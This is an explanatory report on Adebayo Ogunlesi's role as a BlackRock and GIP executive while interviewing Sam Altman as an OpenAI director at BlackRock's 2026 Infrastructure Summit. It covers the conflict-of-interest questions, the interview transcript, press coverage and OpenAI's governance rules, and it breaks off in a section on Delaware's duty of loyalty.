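# Adebayo Ogunlesi's Dual Role in Sam Altman's Interview at BlackRock's 2026 Infrastructure Summit

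## The interview, the two organisations and Ogunlesi's positions

On March 11, 2026, Adebayo Ogunlesi interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, on stage at an infrastructure summit in Washington, D.C. Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), a firm that invests in assets such as power plants and data centers. The asset manager BlackRock owns GIP, and the two hosted the summit together. Ogunlesi also sits on OpenAI's board, so he helps supervise the chief executive he was interviewing.

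According to BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit*, the firm's account of the day, policymakers, corporate executives and labor leaders attended, and the news outlet Semafor was a partner. Attendance was by invitation only. The speaker list BlackRock announced on February 10, 2026, included three members of the US cabinet, senators from both parties, the heads of Chevron and the power company NextEra, and the presidents of two large union bodies. BlackRock also promised "asset owners", meaning pension funds and others whose money firms like BlackRock manage. The list named Ogunlesi and Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, as co-hosts, but did not yet include Altman.

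BlackRock argued that the United States has to build a great deal of infrastructure and needs private money to do it. The firm put the necessary investment at roughly $10 trillion but gave no time period. A month earlier, Witkowski (2026) had reported a much larger BlackRock estimate in *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure ‘bottlenecks’*, of up to $85 trillion over 15 years. That figure is probably global, though Witkowski does not specify. BlackRock earns fees on money placed in infrastructure, so both estimates are best read as the summit host's case for investing.

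Altman represented the demand side in the program. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he described gigawatt-scale data center campuses and a future in which companies sell intelligence as a basic utility that people buy "on a meter". The Blaze used that phrase in its headline, *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026). Lichtenberg does not name the interviewer. The Blaze names Ogunlesi and gives his title at GIP, but does not mention that he sits on OpenAI's board.

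### BlackRock, GIP and OpenAI

BlackRock manages about $14 trillion, nearly all of it other people's money. The firm's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, reported about 24,900 employees and 2025 revenue of $24.2 billion, or less than 20 cents for every $100 under management. When a newspaper reports that BlackRock "owns" part of a company, the owners are usually the clients of its funds, and BlackRock's own gain is mostly the fee. Infrastructure funds tend to charge more than stock index funds and often take a share of the profits as well, which helps to explain why BlackRock wanted a bigger infrastructure business.

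BlackRock announced in January 2024 that it would buy GIP. Beltran (2024), in *Ogunlesi to leave Goldman's board*, put the price at $12.5 billion. BlackRock agreed to pay $3 billion in cash and the rest in about 12 million of its own shares, a structure it said it had chosen to keep GIP's leaders in place and align their interests with those of its stockholders. GIP's managers were to run the combined infrastructure business, including BlackRock's existing part. BlackRock announced the completion of the purchase on October 1, 2024, with Ogunlesi still in charge of a platform of about $170 billion. By February 2026 the platform had passed $189 billion, a little over 1 percent of what BlackRock manages, spread over energy, transport, digital infrastructure, and water and waste.

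OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement in place since October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its stockholders. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time.

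The Foundation controls the Group but held only 26 percent of it at the reorganization, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. A director of OpenAI must therefore serve a charity's mission while overseeing a business in which outside investors own most of the shares.

### Why an AI developer needs an infrastructure investor

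An infrastructure investor raises money from clients that can wait a long time to get it back, such as pension funds and insurers. It uses that money, usually along with a lot of borrowed money, to buy or build assets that people will pay to use for decades, such as airports, pipelines and power plants. Users pay tolls, rents or fees under long contracts, and the investor deducts its own charges and passes the rest to its clients. The steady income suits a client such as a pension fund that has to pay retirees in 2045.

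Developers of AI have the opposite problem. They need compute, the processing capacity for training and running their models, and the data centers that supply it cost billions of dollars up front. BlackRock quotes Altman at the summit calling infrastructure one of the hardest parts of the business: "It's so expensive, you need so much of it". He added that a developer has to commit to it far in advance. A developer can sell shares or borrow to build its own, or it can let another company own the building and power supply and pay to use them over several years. The second option spares the developer the up-front cost, but it still has to make the payments if its customers want less than it expected.

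The Blaze puts the size of Stargate, the construction program that OpenAI and its partners announced in early 2025, at $500 billion by 2029, more than two and a half times everything GIP manages. No single fund could finance it, which is one reason why the industry has been courting many of them, and why a room full of asset owners and politicians was a useful audience for Altman. BlackRock had its own interest in AI infrastructure. In the February announcement, Ogunlesi named the investments "required to support breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" among the "compelling opportunities" for infrastructure investors. A month later he was on stage with Altman, whose company has to procure such investments.

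### Ogunlesi's career and posts

Ogunlesi was born in Ibadan, Nigeria, in 1953. He studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, then took degrees in law and business at Harvard. He clerked for the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, practiced law at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York, and then spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, where he ran global investment banking from 2002 to 2004. He and his partners formed GIP in 2006. He was also a director of Goldman Sachs from 2012 to 2024, and for a time its lead director. In a January 2024 article, Beltran reported that Ogunlesi would leave that board and that BlackRock had agreed to buy GIP.

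Ogunlesi joined two boards after the sale. On November 19, 2024, BlackRock announced his appointment as a non-independent director, the usual label for a director who is also an executive of the company. OpenAI (2025) announced his appointment to its board on January 14, 2025, explaining that his advice would be invaluable "as we navigate the global transformation of AI infrastructure". Ogunlesi called investment in infrastructure key to unlocking AI's potential. His job at BlackRock was therefore a large part of what qualified him for the OpenAI seat.

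In that announcement OpenAI described him as chairman and chief executive of GIP, a senior managing director at BlackRock and a member of BlackRock's board. These are already more positions than the phrase "dual role" suggests. By July 2025 he was also on BlackRock's Global Executive Committee, a group of its senior managers, according to a biography in *A Discussion on Infrastructure*, prepared for a session at CalPERS, California's public pension fund. The reorganization of October 2025 gave him a second board seat at OpenAI, because all the Foundation's directors except the AI researcher Zico Kolter were also to serve on the board of the Group.

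The best evidence of Ogunlesi's positions on the day of the interview is BlackRock's proxy statement, dated thirty days later, on April 10, 2026. It covers everything in the table except the seat on the Group's board.

| Post held on March 11, 2026 | Start, or earliest date in these sources | Source closest to the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman and chief executive, GIP | Founding partner, 2006 | BlackRock, April 2026 |
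| Senior managing director, BlackRock | By November 2024 | BlackRock, April 2026 |
| Member, BlackRock's Global Executive Committee | By July 2025 | BlackRock, April 2026 |
| Director, BlackRock | November 2024 | BlackRock, April 2026 |
| Director, OpenAI Foundation | January 2025, before the nonprofit took that name | BlackRock, April 2026 |
| Director, OpenAI Group | October 2025 | OpenAI, on the structure of October 2025 |
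| Director, Kosmos Energy (oil and gas) | 2004 | BlackRock, April 2026 |
| Director, Callaway Golf | 2010 | BlackRock, April 2026 |
| Director, Terminal Investment Limited (container ports) | By January 2025 | BlackRock, April 2026 |

Of the two OpenAI seats in the table, BlackRock lists only the one at "OpenAI Inc.", which was the nonprofit's legal name before it became the Foundation. The evidence for the seat on the board of the business, which matters more for contracts and fundraising, is OpenAI's own description of its structure. OpenAI also said there that within a year a second Foundation director would give up a vote on the Group's board and become an observer like Kolter, but it did not say who.

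As of December 2026, nothing suggests that Ogunlesi has given up any of the relevant posts. BlackRock's shareholders elected him and the other 18 nominees to its board on May 20, 2026, according to the company's report to the US securities regulator. In July, OpenAI added the bankers David Vélez of Nubank, a digital bank, and Robin Vince of BNY, a custody bank, to both of its boards. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of their appointments does not mention Ogunlesi leaving. This is weaker evidence than a current list of directors, so his seat on the Group's board is a little less certain than his seat at BlackRock.

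With the July appointments, Ogunlesi is no longer the only serving head of a large financial firm on OpenAI's boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the newcomers with a stock market listing that could come as early as 2027. Ogunlesi differs from them in the kind of finance he practices, as his firm invests in the assets that OpenAI needs most.

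From here on, "dual role" refers to Ogunlesi's posts in the first six rows, as an executive of BlackRock and GIP and, at the same time, a director of OpenAI.

### Conflict of interest and misconduct

A conflict of interest arises when another duty or a possible gain could sway how a person carries out a duty. If a GIP fund owned a data center that OpenAI wanted to rent for 15 years, Ogunlesi, as a director of OpenAI, would owe the company his best judgment on whether the rent was too high. As head of GIP, he would also owe the fund's clients the best rent he could get. These duties would conflict even if he were honest, because any cut in the rent would help OpenAI at the expense of the fund's clients.

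On other matters, OpenAI and Ogunlesi's firm have the same interests. Growing demand for AI benefits both OpenAI and the owners of data centers. But shared interests can also create a problem, even if neither side loses in a negotiation. A director whose firm profits from construction might be too ready to approve a very large building program, whereas a director without that interest would ask whether there will be enough customers.

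None of this is misconduct, which requires an act such as hiding an interest or steering a contract to one's own firm. A conflict of interest arises simply from the positions a person holds. Many capable directors have conflicts because the experience that makes them useful usually comes from working in a related business. Companies most commonly handle these conflicts through disclosure and recusal, in which the director withdraws from a discussion or a vote. For example, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join its board, he was also an adviser at the US government's center for testing AI models. The Foundation stated in the same announcement that in his advisory post he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

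Ogunlesi's positions are equally public. OpenAI named his posts at BlackRock when it appointed him, and BlackRock names his seat at OpenAI in its proxy statement. These disclosures count against any claim of concealment, but they don't disclose what he does when the two roles conflict. The stakes of such a conflict have been rising. In October 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported negotiations over a $30 billion funding round.

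One interview can reveal only so much about the ties between companies that develop AI and the investors who pay for data centers. This was a friendly public event where nobody on stage was voting on a lease or setting a price, and both men had reason to want the audience to favor more building. A transcript records only what Altman chose to tell possible financiers and what Ogunlesi chose to ask him. Learning whether Ogunlesi leaves the room when OpenAI's directors discuss a deal with BlackRock would require board rules and minutes. Deal announcements, securities filings and contracts are the places to check whether money has passed between OpenAI and BlackRock, and on what terms. Even complete records on Ogunlesi would cover only one man, and judging whether a financier on the board tends to change how a company borrows and builds requires studying a great many companies that have had one.

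## What the transcript of the interview shows

*Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, by the transcription company Rev, covers about half an hour of the conversation. The transcript starts partway through an answer, labels the two men only "Interviewer" and "Interviewee", and contains some obvious errors, such as "impute" for "compute". The passage about the meter is still reliable, because three news outlets quoted it in the same words. Each timestamp marks the start of a turn or paragraph, so a remark can come a minute or so after its timestamp.

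### How Altman came to talk about a meter

Ogunlesi turned to money at 02:20. OpenAI had announced a $110 billion funding round two weeks earlier, and he had asked ChatGPT how that compared with the largest sums raised on public markets. Altman didn't know. Ogunlesi told him it was "four times as large" as the record, the roughly $25 billion that the oil company Aramco had raised. He then passed on a question someone had asked him: "what are we spending all that money on?"

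Altman answered that it was infrastructure. He said OpenAI spends "a ton of money on infrastructure in advance of revenue" and tries businesses such as advertising that may not be the most profitable, because it believes in an abundance of intelligence. He wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", which he called an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". He also wanted OpenAI to stop being "capacity constrained". Ogunlesi checked that he meant compute, then asked him to explain a statement he had often heard him make, that "compute is revenues".

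The saying makes sense for a company with more customers than it can serve. A model uses compute every time it answers, so if people are waiting for answers, each extra unit of compute brings in a sale. Altman began his explanation with the product, saying that the business of OpenAI and every other model provider "is going to look like selling tokens". Tokens cost more when they come from a bigger model or one that reasons for longer. Some customers will keep a model running in the background all day, and some may eventually spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem.

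At 05:46, in the remark that made the headlines, Altman predicted that intelligence would become a utility, much as power and water are now. Customers would "buy it from us on a meter", he said, and put it to any use they liked. He expected demand to keep climbing. If OpenAI did not have enough compute, he said, either it could not sell the product or the price would get so high that intelligence "kind of goes to rich people". Alternatively, society would decide which uses deserved the limited supply. He thought such "central planning decisions" almost always went badly, and his remedy was "to just flood the market".

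This is conventional economics. When people want more of something than exists, either the price rises until enough of them give up or somebody decides who goes without, though not necessarily a government. According to a CNBC article copied by Newsfilter, Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI and other companies "have to rate limit our products", meaning that they cap how much each customer can use. OpenAI was therefore already rationing compute by its own rules. The argument also covers only the risk of building too little. Altman did not say what happens to the data centers, or to the people who paid for them, if the industry builds too much.

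Taken literally, "too cheap to meter" contradicts the plan to sell by the meter. A power company whose electricity was too cheap to meter would charge a flat fee, or nothing, because reading the meters would cost more than it brought in. The two ideas are compatible only if the price of each token keeps falling while the number of tokens sold rises even faster. A few minutes later, Altman said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4, its latest at the time, over a period he put at roughly 16 months. An answer that once cost $10 would now cost a cent. If OpenAI passed on the whole saving, it would have to sell a thousand times as many answers to take in the same money.

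So the promises to users and investors both depend on enormous growth in use. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* raised a different objection: the phrase suits electricity better than intelligence, and when applied to intelligence it sounds more like "you get what you pay for". Ogunlesi raised neither point. His next words were "Yeah. And obviously a critical part of addressing that compute demand is Stargate."

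That was a friendly response to an idea that should make an owner of data centers somewhat wary. Flooding the market with compute helps whoever buys it, but an owner who has to find a new tenant when a contract ends would rather compute were scarce. The interests of OpenAI and GIP's investors may therefore differ on this point.

### For whom Ogunlesi spoke

Ogunlesi used "we" for OpenAI in five of his turns and for BlackRock in one.

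| Time | Ogunlesi's words | Whom "we" means |
|---|---|---|
| 01:30 | "artificial intelligence that we are developing at OpenAI" | OpenAI |
| 02:39 | "what are we spending all that money on?" | OpenAI, in a question he was passing on |
| 11:49 | "we signed a big contract with Amazon"; "we're building our own chip" | OpenAI |
| 14:07 | "the progress we're making on the chip" | OpenAI |
| 16:31 | "we at BlackRock share that view" | BlackRock |
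| 21:43 | "when we talk to customers in the US" | OpenAI |

Elsewhere "we" meant the United States, as when he assumed that "we're ahead" of China, or people in general.

Ogunlesi may have said "we" about OpenAI's products out of habit, as directors do, after 14 months on its board. It could also mean that he no longer kept the interests of OpenAI and BlackRock apart. If so, he would be expected to say "we" about building and paying for data centers, where the two businesses meet. Instead, he told Altman "you announced that" about Stargate, and said the same of a partnership with construction unions that OpenAI had made public that morning. This is only mild evidence that he still kept the two interests apart, since Altman had made those announcements himself and "you" was the natural word.

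Ogunlesi's use of "we" to mean BlackRock is more telling. He introduced it with "Just so you know", signalling a brief change of role. He evidently knew that listeners would otherwise assume he was speaking for OpenAI, or for nobody in particular, and he kept the two organisations distinct.

Some details point the other way. At 11:49 he first called OpenAI "a big customer" of the chipmakers, in the third person, but switched to "we" before the sentence ended. Designing chips and talking to customers are also the work of a company's managers, which a director normally supervises from some distance. Ogunlesi was co-hosting BlackRock's own event, yet he spoke as BlackRock only once, to praise something OpenAI had done. BlackRock, like OpenAI, needs more electricians, so it had its own reason to like the union partnership. On the same day it announced Future Builders, a $100 million philanthropic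 program to train people for skilled trades, according to its account of the summit.

On balance, a director's habit of speech explains Ogunlesi's pronouns better than a merger of interests does. The pronouns have little bearing on whether he has a conflict of interest, because that depends on the positions he holds. They do show that he questioned Altman as an insider and did not try to hide it.

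### What he asked and what he left out

Sorting the conversation by subject gives a rough idea of Ogunlesi's priorities, though long answers inflate some of the totals.

| Subject | Time | Minutes | What Ogunlesi asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's own work | up to 02:20 | at least 2.3 | How far he relies on AI agents |
| Funding and business model | 02:20 to 06:35 | 4.3 | The funding round, what it pays for, "compute is revenues" |
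| Stargate and power | 06:35 to 11:49 | 5.2 | Progress, surprises, the supply of electricity |
| OpenAI's chip | 11:49 to 14:21 | 2.5 | Why OpenAI is building one, and how it is going |
| Construction workers | 14:21 to 16:31 | 2.2 | The partnership with the unions |
| Other countries and rules for AI | 16:31 to 27:22 | 10.9 | China, India, "democratic AI", American weaknesses |
| The wider economy | 27:22 to 30:24 | 3.0 | Productivity, and whether society is facing the problems |

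More than a third of the interview covered international competition and public policy, a sensible choice for an audience that included cabinet members and senators. About ten more minutes covered buildings, power, chips and labor. Ogunlesi's questions were clear and often useful to a lay audience. At 12:37, for example, he stopped Altman to ask how chips for training models differ from chips for inference, which means running a trained model.

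Several questions gave Altman an opening to promote OpenAI's plans. One, about construction workers, concerned the company's agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an umbrella body for unions. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) had reported that morning that Altman and NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, would announce the agreement, and linked the timing to Altman's appearance at the summit. NABTU (2026) said the two sides would expand training and support union careers in AI construction. Ogunlesi invited Altman to give his version before McGarvey came on stage later that day.

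Altman made his strongest case for investing in infrastructure when he answered the question about China. He expected the scientific principles behind AI to become so well known that they would "fit on a T-shirt". Companies would then differ in their industrial know-how, data and products, and perhaps most of all in "who has the infrastructure and how much of it". He was in effect telling an audience of infrastructure investors that the asset they sell will determine who leads in AI.

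Altman's evidence of demand was an anecdote. He said companies in India had asked how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it for, and had told him he could not leave the room until he agreed. Ogunlesi asked whether American customers were different. Altman thought they were heading the same way, a little more slowly. Neither man gave a figure for orders or revenue.

Those were the obvious figures to ask about in March 2026. According to the CNBC article that Newsfilter copied, Altman said in November that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. In February, OpenAI told investors it was targeting a lower figure, about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Ogunlesi did not ask who loses money if the customers fail to arrive: OpenAI's shareholders, the companies that build and own the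 data centers, or their lenders.

Ogunlesi also didn't ask on what terms OpenAI gets its data centers. CNBC reported that OpenAI owned none and relied on partners such as Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle was leasing the flagship Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and had taken on tens of billions of dollars of debt to build it out. Much depends in such an arrangement on how long the customer has to pay and whether it can leave early. Ogunlesi asked how Stargate was going in the United States and Abu Dhabi. Altman described how it feels to walk around a site with 10,000 workers, and later mentioned extreme weather at Abilene and supply problems. He didn't discuss Abu Dhabi, and Ogunlesi didn't ask about it again. Neither mentioned that OpenAI had just dropped a planned expansion in Texas, which Gizmodo attributed to financing problems.

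A third question was whether BlackRock might invest, and Ogunlesi had good reasons not to raise it. As a director of OpenAI, he knows things about the company that the public does not, and as the head of GIP, he would not want to discuss his funds' plans in front of rivals. His silence is not evidence for or against a deal. But the audience heard the two men talk for half an hour about the need for capital without discussing the possibility that they might one day negotiate over it.

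The 1,000-fold fall in costs also deserved a follow-up, but Ogunlesi moved on to the chip. Altman had brought up the fall because he was hoping for "a miracle" in how much a model can do per watt, to give the industry time to build enough power. An investor might wonder whether such a miracle would make some of the planned data centers unnecessary, though cheaper answers might attract more users, as Altman believes.

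Altman does respond to harder questions when they come up. In a September 2025 CNBC interview that Newsio (2025) reposted, he addressed the worry that OpenAI was planning to build too much, saying he was confident that the technology's long-term value would be "gigantic to society". But having a journalist ask the questions does not guarantee skepticism. Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* summarizes a panel with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, moderated by Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information. Digital Watch found "minimal disagreement or skepticism" among the participants. Conference talks are usually gentle, so the missing questions are weak evidence that Ogunlesi's dual role made this one gentler.

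Altman himself raised the most awkward subject, AI's lack of popularity with the American public. At 24:31 Ogunlesi asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the AI race. Altman named its dependence on global supply chains, the risk of adopting AI too slowly, and policies that might discourage other countries from building on American technology. While discussing adoption, he said that people were blaming data centers for rising electricity prices and that nearly every company that lays off workers points to AI, whatever the real reason.

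Altman's wording left open whether the data centers deserve the blame. Gizmodo held his company and its industry responsible for soaring energy costs, though it acknowledged that AI companies had begun to agree to pay them. David McCormick, a senator from Pennsylvania, told the same summit that people were scared of "these big data centers showing up in their backyards". Local opposition is a financial as well as a political risk for an infrastructure investor, because it can delay or stop a project. In the interview, Ogunlesi next suggested that AI could be the foundation of an immense gain in productivity. By August, Altman was telling Time magazine that "people hate data centers", a remark Fortune (2026) reported as states were tightening their scrutiny of power, water and local costs.

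### How the press identified the interviewer

Rev's transcript does not name the speakers, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn who asked the questions. News outlets differed on who the interviewer was, and many did not identify one.

Gizmodo named Ogunlesi and added that he "happens to be a member of OpenAI's board of directors", but did not mention GIP or his job at BlackRock. Its readers could assume he had no connection to the conference's host. The Blaze gave only his title at GIP, so its readers could reasonably assume he was an outside financier with no part in running OpenAI.

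Other accounts did not mention Ogunlesi. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* (2026) attributed the meter remark to a speech at the summit. The CNBC article called the event a "fireside chat" but did not say with whom. Lichtenberg covered the conversation at length in Fortune without mentioning an interviewer. TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, an online summary apparently written by a machine, wrongly named the interviewer as "Larry Fink (BlackRock CEO and OpenAI board member)". Fink is not on OpenAI's board, but TeamDay's summary was the only one of these accounts to connect the interviewer with both companies.

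None of the five news articles gives both of Ogunlesi's roles, although journalists had known about them for more than a year. When he joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, NBC Miami carried a CNBC report that covered both the appointment and his career at GIP. The 2026 articles most likely left this out because they were about a quotable sentence from Altman rather than Ogunlesi's appointment, and most of the writers needed only the sentence and where he said it. There is no sign that anyone asked them to leave Ogunlesi out.

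The omission still matters because knowing both of Ogunlesi's roles changes how readers understand Altman's statement that "People buy it from us on a meter." Ogunlesi helps oversee OpenAI and also runs a firm that invests in the infrastructure used to supply that metered service. A reader who knew only one of these facts would miss the connection between the two businesses.

### Whether anyone disclosed the board seat on stage

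Rev's transcript begins too late to settle this. It opens with the second of two milestones that Altman preferred to the vague term "artificial general intelligence". TeamDay quotes him on the first, the moment when data centers hold more cognitive capacity than exists outside them, which he put at "maybe late 2028". Lichtenberg reports the same date, and also a remark that AI had recently crossed a threshold into "major economic utility". Rev's transcript includes none of this, so it is missing at least several of Altman's opening remarks and any introduction, where a host would normally say who the speakers are.

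One small clue is that Ogunlesi did not explain the "we" when he spoke of what "we are developing at OpenAI", though he later asked Altman to define inference because not everyone in the audience was "AI proficient". He may have left the "we" unexplained because someone had already mentioned his board seat, because he assumed everyone knew, or because he gave it no thought. At a minimum, anyone listening closely at 01:30 learned that he had some connection with OpenAI, though not that he was one of the directors who supervise Altman.

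A recording of the session's introduction should show whether the audience heard about both roles. DIRECTV's *Gov. Whitmer D-MI & Energy Secy. Wright at BlackRock Infrastructure Summit* is a television listing for a program about the summit that includes Altman among the speakers. That program, or another video of the session, may include the introduction. Until someone checks, it would be wrong to say that Ogunlesi or BlackRock either disclosed or concealed the seat on stage.

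The interview was part of a corporate conference, not journalism, so Ogunlesi would not have broken journalistic rules even if he had said nothing about his dual role. Readers expect a reporter to be independent of the interviewee or to disclose any connection. A company hosting a conference may put its own executive on stage with a business partner, and guests at an invitation-only event understand that the company chose the speakers to suit its purposes. The distinction was a little less clear to people who saw the clips later, because BlackRock held the summit in partnership with Semafor, a news outlet.

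BlackRock could easily have disclosed Ogunlesi's OpenAI board seat in writing. Its advance announcement gave his title at GIP but not the board seat, and its page about the day quotes Altman on the cost of infrastructure without naming Ogunlesi. Two weeks after the interview, the news outlet Axios (2026) listed the sponsors of its own Washington AI summit near the top of its report, including Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Sponsorship differs from a moderator's board seat, but disclosing either helps readers judge what they are reading.

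## What governance documents and conflict-of-interest rules show

Ogunlesi's obligations when the interests of OpenAI and GIP conflict depend on OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, its conflict policy, and the corporate law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and BlackRock are incorporated. An introduction on stage could have told the summit audience that he sits on OpenAI's board, but it would not have explained these obligations.

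### Two boards with nearly the same members

In June 2026, OpenAI listed eight directors of the Foundation: Altman and seven people it called independent, including Ogunlesi. After three later appointments, the Foundation has 11 directors and the Group has nine, all of whom are also Foundation directors.

The Foundation can appoint the Group's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N, under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which OpenAI accepted the state's conditions for its reorganization. Other stockholders have some say in removing directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and former OpenAI staff who campaigned against the change, explains that stockholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.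 If every share carries one vote, removing a director the Foundation wanted to keep would have taken about 90 percent of the shares outside its 26 percent stake. In practice the Foundation's board, whose 11 members include Ogunlesi, decides whether he stays on the Group's board.

Both states asked for slightly more separation between the Foundation's board and the Group's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of its safety committee, must not serve on the Group's board. California called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides that chair. OpenAI had promised that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that it would be one of the existing directors, possibly Ogunlesi.

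Instead, the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026, and he attends the Group's meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. The appointment clearly fits Delaware's version. It fits California's if "current" means anyone on the board at the deadline, and less well if it means someone already on the board when OpenAI signed the agreement. The Foundation mentioned its commitments to the attorneys general when it announced the appointment, but did not specify that Christiano filled the second seat. Most likely OpenAI considers the condition met and Ogunlesi keeps both seats.

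### What "independent" means at OpenAI

OpenAI calls Ogunlesi independent and BlackRock does not, which is consistent because he works for BlackRock and not for OpenAI. His job at BlackRock might still compromise his independence at OpenAI, depending on how independence is defined.

Under the California agreement, independent directors of the Group may not be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The word "could" makes this standard strict, because it rules out a tie that might sway a director even if it never has. However, the agreement sets no limit on the money that may pass between OpenAI and a director's employer, and it leaves the Group's own board to determine which of its members meet the standard.

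Not For Private Gain objected to that arrangement from the start. Its next review (Not For Private Gain, 2026) found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs a company that is a large OpenAI customer. Ogunlesi is one of the six because GIP is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

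Eight of the Group's nine directors are independent if only a job at OpenAI disqualifies them. Only three are if any tie on the critics' list counts, which would mean OpenAI has broken its promise of an independent majority. The critics' standard seems too strict for some of the six directors it disqualifies, since a software subscription is unlikely to sway a bank's chief executive. Ogunlesi's tie is harder to dismiss, because compute is among OpenAI's largest costs.

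The label also makes him eligible for the Group's Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance committees, which the California agreement limits to independent directors. Companies commonly have the audit committee review deals with insiders, so he could sit on the committee most likely to review any deal with his employer. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the committees existed or who was on them. It had also kept the details of its conflict-of-interest policy private. The agreement requires the policy to be "robust" but does not specify what it must contain.

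On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. This is the strongest of the states' conditions, but it would rarely apply to data-center rent, which is an ordinary commercial matter. A lease also does not require the Foundation's written approval or advance notice to California. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta focused mainly on the proper use of charitable assets, safety, and keeping OpenAI in California.

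Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties. The Group's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers, so an officer of the business helps train the people who supervise the business on the charity's behalf.

### What Ogunlesi stands to gain at BlackRock

BlackRock's (2026) proxy statement gives a fairly detailed account of Ogunlesi's financial interests but omits the part that would matter most in a negotiation with OpenAI.

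| Interest | Size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock shares | 1,794,477, or 1.16% of the company | BlackRock's share price |
| Pay for 2025 | $4,038,215, including a bonus of about $3.8 million | Mostly BlackRock's discretion |
| Carried interest and performance fees from certain GIP funds | Not disclosed | The profits of those funds |
| Right to invest alongside certain GIP funds | Not disclosed | The returns on those investments |
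| Lease of an aircraft to GIP through his own company | $6.0 million cost to BlackRock in 2025 | His business travel |

Ogunlesi's shares were worth about $1.7 billion on March 31, 2026, more than 400 times his pay for the year. That value uses the closing price of $961.71 recorded in PortfolioSavvy's *William E. Ford* (2026), a copy of another director's filing. Ogunlesi owns about seven times as many shares as Larry Fink, and 60 percent of all the shares held by BlackRock's directors and executive officers. He presumably received most of his shares for selling GIP.

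Ogunlesi's BlackRock shares gain about $1.2 million for every $100 million added to the company's value, but one lease would barely move the price of a company worth about $150 billion. In a single deal, carried interest could matter more. This is the share of a fund's profit, often 20 percent, that goes to its managers after clients have received their money back and usually a minimum return. If a fund collected an extra $10 million a year in rent for 15 years, its managers' 20 percent share of that $150 million would be $30 million, and a manager entitled to a tenth of that would get $3 million. Ogunlesi's actual percentage and the funds it covers are unknown. BlackRock promises to report these payments when it makes them, and his 2025 pay included none. It consisted entirely of salary, bonus and medical premiums.

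The proxy statement's section on related-party transactions does not mention OpenAI, and its only entry for Ogunlesi is the aircraft lease. BlackRock's policy covers deals above $120,000 in which a director has a direct or indirect material interest. Under the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a seat on another company's board does not by itself give a director a material interest in that company's deals. BlackRock could therefore have done business with OpenAI without listing it, so the omission is only weak evidence that the two companies had no dealings.

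OpenAI's disclosures could reveal more, because Ogunlesi is an employee and a large shareholder of BlackRock as well as a director. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A company going public generally has to describe three years of related-party transactions in its prospectus, so OpenAI would have to consider whether each deal with BlackRock qualifies.

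BlackRock's shareholders do not seem worried about Ogunlesi's dual role. In May 2026 they cast 118.9 million votes for him and 2.1 million against, according to Boardroom Alpha. But they were choosing someone to serve BlackRock, which may well benefit from having an executive on OpenAI's board.

### The duty of loyalty in Delaware

A director has a duty of loyalty to put the company's interests before the director's own and anyone else's. Ogunlesi owes this duty in full to each of OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and BlackRock. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983.

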